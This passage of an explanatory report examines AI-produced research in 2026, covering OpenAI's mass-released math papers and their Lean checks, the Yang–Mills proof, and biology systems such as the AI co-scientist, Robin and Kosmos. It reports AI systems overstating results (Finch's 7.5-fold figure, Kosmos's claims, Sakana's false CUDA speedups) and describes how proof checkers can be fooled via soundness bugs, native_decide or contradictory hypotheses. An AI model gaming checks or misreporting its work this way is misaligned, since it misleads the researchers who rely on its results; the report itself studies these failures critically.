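The complaint about the non-sofic group mainly concerns advertising, and OpenAI largely fixed the problem by changing the release. Miller's complaint is more serious because it concerns the paper itself. By ordinary academic standards, leaving out the source of a key argument is a fault, whoever wrote the proof. Whether it is misconduct depends partly on intent, which is hard to judge when a model supplies the argument. The model may have learned the argument in training without its operators noticing, a risk that Feng and colleagues called "subconscious plagiarism".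 But the operators could have asked a specialist to read the manuscript before announcing it, and a specialist would probably have recognized the argument.

Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) recounts that Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on the problem of matching expanders. After the announcement, Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered its training data and whether the system could have read them while it worked on the proof. Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom came to consider the answer dishonest because he thought it addressed only direct access to the conversations. He was also surprised that Astra had taken the same approach as he had, when most researchers favored another.

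Thom does not claim to have proof, and Kun and Thom's published theorems are enough to explain why a model would try that approach. OpenAI faced a similar dispute over its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. It denied accessing specific user data but could not rule out that de-identified data from the researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models.

Mathematicians were already building on the theorem, and those who objected to its presentation evidently thought the mathematics was worth using. MathWorld lists a paper by Fournier-Facio from August 14 on a non-sofic group with an extra property, one by Kun and Thom from August 20, and another by Ersoy from October.

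Some of the other write-ups were hard to learn from. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses the theorem that when two separated players share quantum entanglement, their chance of winning many rounds of a game played at once falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Yuen complains that OpenAI's manuscript explains routine setup at length but introduces its central new step in passing, deep in the paper. In a human-written paper, that would make him suspect the authors were hiding something.

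### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Unlike the August announcement, this one included the number of problems posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed.

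Leech and colleagues count 90 of the problems among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, though AI models compiled that ranking. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, so the model mostly proved general statements rather than finding exceptions to them.

The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the withdrawn papers concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

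| Outcome | Number | Share of 722 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 3 | 0.4% |
| Repaired by October 10 | 14 | 1.9% |
| No reported change by then | 705 | 97.6% |

The number of withdrawals was still three when Xena discussed the release on November 12. That is remarkably few for 722 papers, but it is a minimum, since specialists cannot have read them all closely in five weeks. Mathematicians had graded Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems one by one and found that 68.5% of those they could judge were wrong. Nobody has graded the October papers that way. Constantin notes that OpenAI itself warned that results without a formal proof could have issues, and that its mathematical advisers called the release a beginning rather than a completion.

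The withdrawals also show why one should not assess each of the 722 papers in isolation. One example is a 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether an algorithm can decide, for every equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, if it has a solution in fractions. (This one does, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5.) The manuscript's proof depends on two other new papers in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal error, the final theorem would have about a 6% chance of resting on one.

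The result with the strongest early support concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on the center line of a strip between 0 and 1. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at each edge. The model's 199-page paper excludes zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

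The paper shows that the predicted number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the error is at most around 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to around 10⁴⁰. The Lean statement of the new theorem is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misstatement. They also link to a replication of the check. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, from which the October theorem follows directly. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long.

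The proofs vary in originality. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) tries to identify the central idea behind each result and labels it a new device, a new criterion or a combination of known ideas. It labels the idea behind the proof of the ionization conjecture, which limits how many extra electrons an atom can hold, a new device. The proof uses hypothetical blurry measurements of the electrons' positions and shows that conditioning on an outcome raises the energy by an amount that does not depend on the number of electrons. A construction of fluid flows that can carry out any computation is instead labeled a combination, of three known ideas. Lean covers only companion results for the ionization proof and only lemmas for the fluid construction, so readers still have to check both main arguments themselves.

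### How much of the release Lean covers

Published figures for the share of the October release with Lean proofs range from about a third to 45%, mainly because their sources count different things.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues, October 10 | 42% | Results with a complete Lean certificate |
| Quanta Magazine, November 11 | About a third | Results with formal proofs |
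| Xena, November 12 | About 45% | Papers with any Lean code |
| Xena, November 12 | 290 | Theorems with Lean code |

The 45% figure is about 325 of the 722 papers and includes code that proves only part of a paper. The 42% figure counts complete certificates. If it is a share of the 372 problems, like the other percentages from Leech and colleagues, it is about 156 problems. The two figures are compatible because there are almost two papers per problem.

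Xena also found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Reducing the 45% by the same proportion leaves 39% of papers. Dividing the remaining 252 theorems by 722 gives 35%, close to the "about a third" in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By any of these counts, most of the papers had no formal proof of their main result. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

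That share could rise quickly. AI formalization, the translation of ordinary proofs into checkable code, improved over the summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. In May, a Meta paper that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. Formalizing the remaining October papers would catch sign errors like the one that led to the withdrawals, but only if the formal statements are correct.

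### What to ask about a Lean proof

Xena's post lists the questions to settle before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, especially when an AI wrote the code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier fails this test because it is false when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.

A mismatch can also arise when the code proves less than the paper claims. One October paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. Multiplicity is a number that measures how badly behaved a point on a geometric object is. The conjecture is that when one algebraic structure extends another in a suitable way, the larger one never has a lower multiplicity. The paper's Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, an intermediate result. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement, and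 OpenAI never said that the code proved more. But a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The definitions used in a formal statement can be harder to check than the statement itself. The startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal statement means, and knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This evidence is weaker when a definition is too broad, because a list that includes too many groups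 can still be complete.

OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, was also disputed. It shows that a flow subject to an outside force can break down in finite time, and its Lean certificate is about 230,000 lines long. The version without a force is more interesting and probably much harder. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that critics questioned both the credit for the proof and whether its formal statement captured the informal one.

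The conditions on the force are crucial in such a theorem. For a flow with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity *ν*, one can define the force as

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*

Someone could write down an incompressible flow that breaks down and compute the force that produces it. The flow would then satisfy the forced equations automatically. The theorem is interesting only if the force stays well behaved while the flow does not, so a formal statement without this requirement would be nearly worthless. Experts would therefore examine OpenAI's statement closely, though this does not mean that it had that flaw.

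The next check in Xena is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process it from start to finish. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and when Anthropic asked the post's author to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile. He got it to compile only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in an isolated environment, since AI-generated code could in principle delete files.

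Code that compiles can still rely on unproved assumptions. In the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, although he could imagine assuming an important earlier result that was too hard to formalize. He also warned that an AI might make a theorem look meaningful by declaring contradictory variables above it. Someone reading only the theorem's final lines could miss the contradiction. Such tricks were rare when he wrote.

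A tool called Comparator automates part of this work. According to Lean's documentation, the user supplies one file with the trusted statement and another with the proof. Comparator checks that the proof establishes the stated theorem using only permitted axioms, and it can repeat the check with a second kernel. OpenAI's repository includes statement files for Comparator, but the file for the paper on Lech's conjecture contains only Corollary 5.4. A successful check would therefore confirm the corollary but not the conjecture.

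As of November 12, nobody had systematically applied these tests to the October release. Xena had no reason to expect the proofs to fail them.

### The soundness bug

A *soundness bug* is a defect that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to prove anything. Suppose Lean accepts both a statement *P* and its negation. Since *P* is true, "*P* or *Q*" is true for any statement *Q*. But *P* is also false, so *Q* must be true. An AI that found such a bug could "prove" a famous conjecture without doing any of the mathematics.

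Lean had a bug of this kind in its kernel in 2026, and a postmortem on it appeared on August 1, the day OpenAI announced its ten results. Xena mentions the bug as a reason some people give for distrusting Lean proofs altogether. That seems too pessimistic, because nobody seems to have traced an error in any of OpenAI's results to the bug, and anyone can rerun a Lean proof on a corrected kernel or on one of the other kernels described earlier.

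A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September exploited a different weakness. The security company Trail of Bits published it as a demonstration, and the Lean team quickly fixed the problem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof used native_decide, a command that compiles a calculation into fast machine code and accepts the answer. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Ordinary mathematical proofs in Lean use up to three standard axioms. Listing the axioms behind the false proof showed a fourth, which a reader who followed Lean's own guidance would have noticed.

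### The Yang–Mills proof

In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, according to 4 gravitons' physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026). Physicists have used such theories successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Proving existence is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is proving that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for any state other than empty space.

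At first, only five physicists and mathematicians could read the proof. OpenAI had sent it to a committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, which decided to check it before making it public. An advisory group of nine mathematicians demanded its immediate release, according to Lausson's *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (2026). The committee agreed to publish the Lean version first, and that code went online on November 10. The written proof, which is 1,147 pages long according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026), was to follow later.

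The committee spent much of its effort on definitions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in a November 3 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking that the terms in the Lean proof had their standard meanings in physics and mathematics. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

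In an extreme case, a theorem could be correct but too weak because it established only that some quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the usual axioms. A theory of particles that never interact would satisfy them, and physicists have known how to construct one for decades. To prove that Yang–Mills theory exists, the formal statement also has to include properties that distinguish it from simpler theories. OpenAI's theorem was presumably much closer to what was needed, since the committee called it only a bit too weak, but Lean would have accepted the proof in either case.

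The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. As with the sphere-packing result, the complaint does not affect whether the theorem is true, but readers cannot judge how much of the achievement belongs to the model until someone identifies which parts came from earlier papers.

Douglas and colleagues took these two problems as evidence that a short, fixed delay before publication is useful, because the proof can then appear with an account of what it establishes. Their experience partly supports this, but outside mathematicians could have found the same problems if OpenAI had published the proof immediately, and the secrecy kept them from trying. The committee accepted that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. It will release material as it arrives until physicists have discussed the question openly. On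 November 25, it published everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew about.

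## AI co-scientist, Robin and Kosmos: biological hypotheses that passed tests

A biological hypothesis has to be tested by experiment, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

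Google's AI co-scientist, FutureHouse's Robin and Edison Scientific's Kosmos, all announced in 2025, produced biological hypotheses that passed some test. The disputes are mostly about how much of each hypothesis was already in the literature and how far results in cells apply to patients.

### How the AI co-scientist ranks its ideas

The AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 language model. A scientist states a goal, and one agent drafts hypotheses. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, a second agent reviews them for quality, novelty and plausibility, a third ranks them, a fourth revises the top-ranked ones, and a fifth turns the criticism into advice for the other agents. The first ideas arrive within 15 minutes, and the agents keep debating and revising them for hours or days.

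The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner gains points. In the chess formula, a player rated *A* beats one rated *B* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. A hypothesis's rating therefore predicts how often the model will choose it over others, not how likely it is to be true, and one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong.

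Some of the winning ideas were tested in a laboratory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls this a rare case of an idea-generating system whose ideas got experimental support and not just good reviews. Google's team asked for existing drugs that would stop leukemia cells from growing, and Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that candidates held up in cell assays. The other two examples, on bacterial viruses and liver scarring, drew more criticism.

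### Shells that borrow tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell containing its DNA and a tail that attaches to certain bacteria and injects the DNA. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies stretches of DNA that use phages to move between bacteria. One family, called cf-PICIs, makes its own shells. cf-PICIs turn up in many bacterial species, which was puzzling because any one phage can infect only a narrow range.

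He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), who include Penadés, found in the laboratory that cf-PICI shells attach to tails from phages of unrelated species. Since the tail determines which bacteria receive the DNA, a cf-PICI that can use many kinds of tail can enter many kinds of bacteria.

Before publishing this, Penadés asked the co-scientist to solve the puzzle. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the group deliberately chose a question it had already explored in its own experiments. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

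A simpler explanation is that the system drew on the group's 2023 paper about how this same family "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reports that the system had received that paper. When they published it, the researchers thought that the shells could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells can also pick up tails floating outside cells.

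So the co-scientist already had the idea of stolen tails and only had to drop a restriction. New Scientist suggests it may have reached the right answer because it overlooked that restriction, which had held the humans back. Penadés largely agrees that the ingredients were available, saying "Everything was already published, but in different bits." A manuscript version of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Google's main paper on the system, describes the hypothesis as independent and based on "only minimal background information". That description is misleading if the background included the 2023 paper.

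In reply to the criticism, Penadés says that combining the pieces was still hard. He tried other AI systems then on the market, and none found the answer. Some failed even when he gave them the paper that contained it. He had received no money from Google and expects its system to be "game-changing".

The experiment was a well-designed test of validity because the system could not have read the unpublished result, but it covered only one question. If a reader of the 2023 paper could think of five plausible explanations, including the right one, and ranked them at random, the right one would come first a fifth of the time. The lower-ranked hypotheses may be more informative about the system's usefulness, since the group had not worked out their answers in advance. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés and colleagues, 2025) assesses the top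 five and says that some opened new lines of research in the group's laboratories.

### Drugs against liver scarring

In liver fibrosis, injury turns certain liver cells into myofibroblasts, which fill the organ with collagen. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the co-scientist for testable hypotheses about the role in the disease of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without changing the DNA sequence. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that the co-scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Peltz read the literature and picked two targets himself, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

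The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny clumps of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They put 10,000 young liver cells in each well and, three days later, added TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, with or without a drug. A gene edit made the collagen-producing cells fluoresce, so the team could track scarring under a microscope over the following weeks. A dye marked cell nuclei to show whether the drug was killing cells.

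| Target blocked | Who proposed it | Less scarring in organoids | TGFβ's chromatin changes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGFβ receptor | Already known | Yes | 100% |
| p38 | Already known | Yes | 94% |
| HDACs (vorinostat) | AI co-scientist | Yes | 91% |
| GSK3β | Already known | Yes | 84% |
| BRD4 | AI co-scientist | Yes | 43% |
| DNMT1 | AI co-scientist | No, and toxic | – |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No | – |
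| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No | – |

The 91% for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, is a reduction in DNA packaging changes, not in scar tissue. TGFβ changed the packaging around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced that number to about 57. Two of the three drugs already known to work in these organoids did better on the same measure.

Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist, "The drugs identified are all well established to be antifibrotic," and said the result was nothing new. Peltz replied that two of the AI's three suggestions had worked and neither of his own had, although more evidence supported his.

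That reply is about whether the AI chooses well, not whether its choices were new. It is also weak statistically. If the AI's three choices and Peltz's two were equally promising, and exactly two of the five worked, there would be a 30% chance that both were the AI's.

Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat for liver fibrosis. They then acknowledge a "very limited amount" of earlier data, in which the drug suppressed the activation of scar-forming cells in culture and reduced liver injury and fibrosis in rodents. The researchers who ran those rodent studies had at least considered it for fibrosis. Google DeepMind responds in *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) that only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to the disease. O'Reilly's "well established" may therefore be too strong for vorinostat, but the idea that it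 affects fibrosis was not new.

*Nature* published Google's main paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), on May 19, 2026, more than a year after O'Reilly's objection. The published version still describes the liver work as a search for "novel therapeutic targets". It also says that experts selected the three tested hypotheses from the system's top-ranked ones.

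### Robin's loop from papers to cells

FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, built Robin to cover more of the research process. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three specialized agents. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyzes data. People do the laboratory work.

The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a major cause of blindness. Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensitive cells. RPE cells swallow and digest the worn-out tips that the light-sensitive cells shed, a process called phagocytosis. They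 do this less well in people with AMD, so Robin suggested looking for drugs that would make RPE cells swallow more.

Robin reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs or combinations, and ranked them in a second tournament. The researchers tested the top five. They treated RPE cells with each drug for an hour, then added small beads for three hours. The beads light up in the acidic compartment where a cell digests its food, so a brighter cell had swallowed more of them. The researchers measured each cell's brightness with a flow cytometer, which passes cells through a laser one at a time.

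One of the five, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. The experiment showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved to treat glaucoma.

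### Was the effect 7.5-fold or 1.75-fold?

In Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, a 650% increase. A human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold, a 75% increase. Ghareeb and colleagues reported Finch's result in the main text and figure, and put the human result in parentheses and in the supplement.

Such a gap can arise without an arithmetic mistake. An analyst of flow cytometry data has to decide which signals are debris, clumps or dead cells, and how to summarize the rest. If a drug makes every cell 1.75 times as bright, average brightness rises 1.75-fold. But if the analyst instead counts the cells above a cutoff that only 2% of untreated cells exceed, that share could rise to 15%, a 7.5-fold increase, given a typical spread of brightness. Both numbers would correctly describe the same cells, but the larger one would be a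 poor guide to how much more material the cells had swallowed.

Robin can run Finch ten times on the same data and combine the results. This reduces random variation between runs but cannot correct a choice that most runs share. The human analysis confirms that ripasudil had an effect, and the smaller figure seems safer to quote. Ghareeb and colleagues also say that properly comparing ripasudil with Y-27632 would need different doses and longer treatment.

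### What was new about ripasudil

*Robin* says in its abstract that nobody had ever proposed ripasudil for dry AMD, but its discussion section makes a narrower claim. It acknowledges there that researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, the form in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and for similar retinal diseases. It claims only that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis.

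Most of the reasoning behind the proposal had also been published already. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had suggested Y-27632 and found that its literature search included a paper showing that the drug increases phagocytosis in human RPE cells that are slow at it. They cite the same paper, along with two others, as evidence that phagocytosis declines with age and in people with AMD. A specialist who had read it could easily have gone on to suggest a ROCK inhibitor for dry AMD, and then to choose one that doctors already use in the eye.

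Nobody seems to have taken that step in print, so the narrow claim may well be right. Robin's stated purpose was to find overlooked connections of this kind. Ghareeb and colleagues point out that scientists had known the molecular action of the cancer drug dabrafenib for about ten years before they found that it protects hearing. But Robin's result is closer to GPT-5's literature searches on the Erdős problems than to the discovery of a new mechanism. *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks*, a news article on Robin and the co-scientist, describes both systems' hypotheses as "largely straightforward", of the form "this drug will work for that".

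### From a dish to a patient

Ghareeb and colleagues write in their abstract that they identified "a novel treatment" for dry AMD. Their experiment showed that RPE cells swallow more beads for a few hours after a dose of ripasudil. Several things would have to be true before that helped a patient:

- The cells would have to swallow more of what the eye produces. Robin had recommended testing with pieces of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used beads because they had them available.
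- The drug would have to reach the RPE, at the back of the eye, in a sufficient amount. Glaucoma drugs act mainly at the front.
- The effect would have to last. Dry AMD develops over years, and the assay took about four hours.
- Poor phagocytosis would have to be a cause of vision loss and not only a sign of damaged cells.

The assay tests none of these, but it is useful for discarding drugs that do nothing. Ripasudil's record of safe use in the eye would shorten later trials. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the Robin paper on the same day as Google's. According to the journal's press release, carried by Nature Asia (2026), the authors caution that such treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

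The liver organoids are more realistic than a layer of cells, since they contain several cell types and form thick collagen fibers. But the researchers added each drug together with TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scarring, while patients usually already have scars when they see a doctor. The organoids also lack immune cells, which are important in liver disease. According to PsyPost, Peltz has since said that he is testing whether vorinostat reduces established fibrosis and is talking to drug companies.

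One of Peltz's failed choices was EZH2, which he had picked because drugs that block it reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. Yet an EZH2 inhibitor did nothing in the organoids. Either the mice or the organoids could be the better guide to human patients, and only a clinical trial would settle it. If the mice are better, a good drug failed the organoid test, and Peltz's comparison between his choices and the AI's is much less meaningful. Guan and colleagues mention that many drugs with promising preclinical results against liver fibrosis have failed in clinical trials. Scannell and Bosley describe this problem of predictive validity.

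### The audit of Kosmos

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, whose team overlaps with Robin's. It runs no laboratory experiments. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and for up to 12 hours agents analyze the data and search the literature in parallel. They record what they find in a shared summary that guides the next round. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that an average run writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

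The company had outside scientists grade 102 statements from three reports. The graders did not see Kosmos's code or sources. They tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, then marked it as supported or refuted.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
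| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts are the ones that fit all four published percentages. The weakest result comes from only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Synthesis statements interpret the results, so they usually state the discovery. If a conclusion depends on one analysis, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, and errors are independent, all three would be right only 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). Mitchener and colleagues say that each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five would be wrong, and the reader would not know which.

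Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and probably mistakes statistical significance for scientific value. It also creates unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. They add that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, so an expert has to judge it, which takes a long time. Their collaborators estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of the collaborators' own research, but that figure does not subtract the time needed to find the errors.

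### Seven discoveries, mostly of known things

The abstract of *Kosmos* lists seven discoveries, of which three reproduce earlier findings and four "make novel contributions". The body of the paper sorts them into more categories.

| Subject | What Kosmos reported | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | Cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Repeats a finding that was unpublished at the time |
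| Solar cells | Humidity during heating matters most | Repeats a preprint |
| Wiring of neurons | Numbers of connections follow a log-normal curve | Repeats a preprint |
| Heart scarring | The protein SOD2 may protect against it | Adds support to an existing finding |
| Type 2 diabetes | A gene variant may protect by acting on the gene SSR1 | Adds support to an existing finding |
| Alzheimer's disease | A way to date the loss of proteins around neurons | New method |
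| Aging neurons | Loss of certain membrane proteins may mark them for removal | New finding |

Three of the seven therefore repeat known results, and two more add evidence for conclusions people had already reached. Only the last is a finding that, according to the paper, human researchers had missed.

The repeats are useful tests because a correct answer exists. In the first, nine of Kosmos's top 15 molecules matched those in the original study. The preprint on neurons was public when Kosmos ran, so the team repeated the run with language models trained before the preprint appeared and got the same main results. This is decent evidence that Kosmos had not simply memorized them. In the solar-cell run, Kosmos also found a previously unreported relationship between solvent vapor and electric current, which the original researchers then confirmed.

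The heart example shows that the errors tend to occur in explaining results rather than in calculating them. Kosmos and a human team analyzed the same genetic data, and each found 32 proteins that met the threshold, 31 of them the same. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the scientists had told Kosmos which software packages to use. Kosmos's calculation was right, but it then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds. Current databases do not predict such a site there, so this explanation is at best unsupported.

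In the diabetes example, part of the proposed mechanism depends on a statistical test with a *p*-value of 0.042, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Kosmos was looking for a match with any of 12 regulatory proteins. If it tested all 12 independently and did not correct for multiple tests, it would have had a 46% chance of getting at least one *p*-value below 0.05 from random data.

The finding about aging neurons has the most support. Flippases are proteins that keep a certain fat on the inner side of a cell's membrane. When that fat appears on the outside, immune cells in the brain treat it as a signal to eat the cell. Kosmos found that flippase genes become less active with age in a group of neurons that Alzheimer's disease affects early, while genes for eating cells become more active in nearby immune cells. The researchers saw a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's mouse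 data, and a comparable pattern in human brain tissue from early-stage Alzheimer's.

All of this evidence is about gene activity, so it does not show that the fat reaches the outside of these neurons or that immune cells then eat the neurons. Ordinary laboratory measurements could test both steps, but until someone makes them, the mechanism is a plausible hypothesis. Many of the scientists who confirmed the seven results had also supplied the data and are co-authors of the paper, so the confirmations are not fully independent.

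### Anthropic's repeating DNA pattern

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced what it called the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents propose ideas and human scientists run the experiments. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the pattern comes from the genetic code of viruses. Anthropic said that nobody had cataloged the pattern before and compared it to the repeats that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

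One biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. This objection spread widely, and the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed it. By the biologist's standard, Anthropic had announced a lead rather than a discovery. The comparison with CRISPR arguably supports the critics, since CRISPR became important only when biologists understood how it worked.

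Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had already discovered the same pattern. He regularly discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's system had learned of the pattern from those conversations. Anthropic denied it, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude. His suspicion resembles Andreas Thom's about OpenAI's non-sofic group. Penadés had a similar worry about Google, but in his case there was an innocent explanation in the 2023 paper. If Mestre's team had not published its finding, Anthropic could not have found it by searching the literature. Outsiders cannot check the company's denial without access to its training data and logs.

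## The AI Scientist: software that judges the novelty of its own papers

In most of the earlier disputes, outsiders found the precedent after publication. Sakana AI, the company that reported false speedups for its CUDA kernels, built a search for precedents into its AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers from start to finish. The program searches a database of papers for each of its ideas and drops those that seem to be there already. It also reviews the finished papers. Independent researchers found that the search let well-known ideas through. Human reviewers don't agree with one another very often, and the program's reviews agree with human decisions at about the same rate.

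### From a template to a finished paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the software. A person supplies a short program that runs a small experiment, such as training a language model on the works of Shakespeare. A language model proposes ways to extend the experiment and scores each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, in up to ten rounds. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

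Next, a coding assistant called Aider edits the program and runs up to five experiments, trying up to four times to repair each one that crashes. Aider fills in a conference template from its notes on the results, and the system searches Semantic Scholar again for papers to cite. Each paper costs less than $15 to produce.

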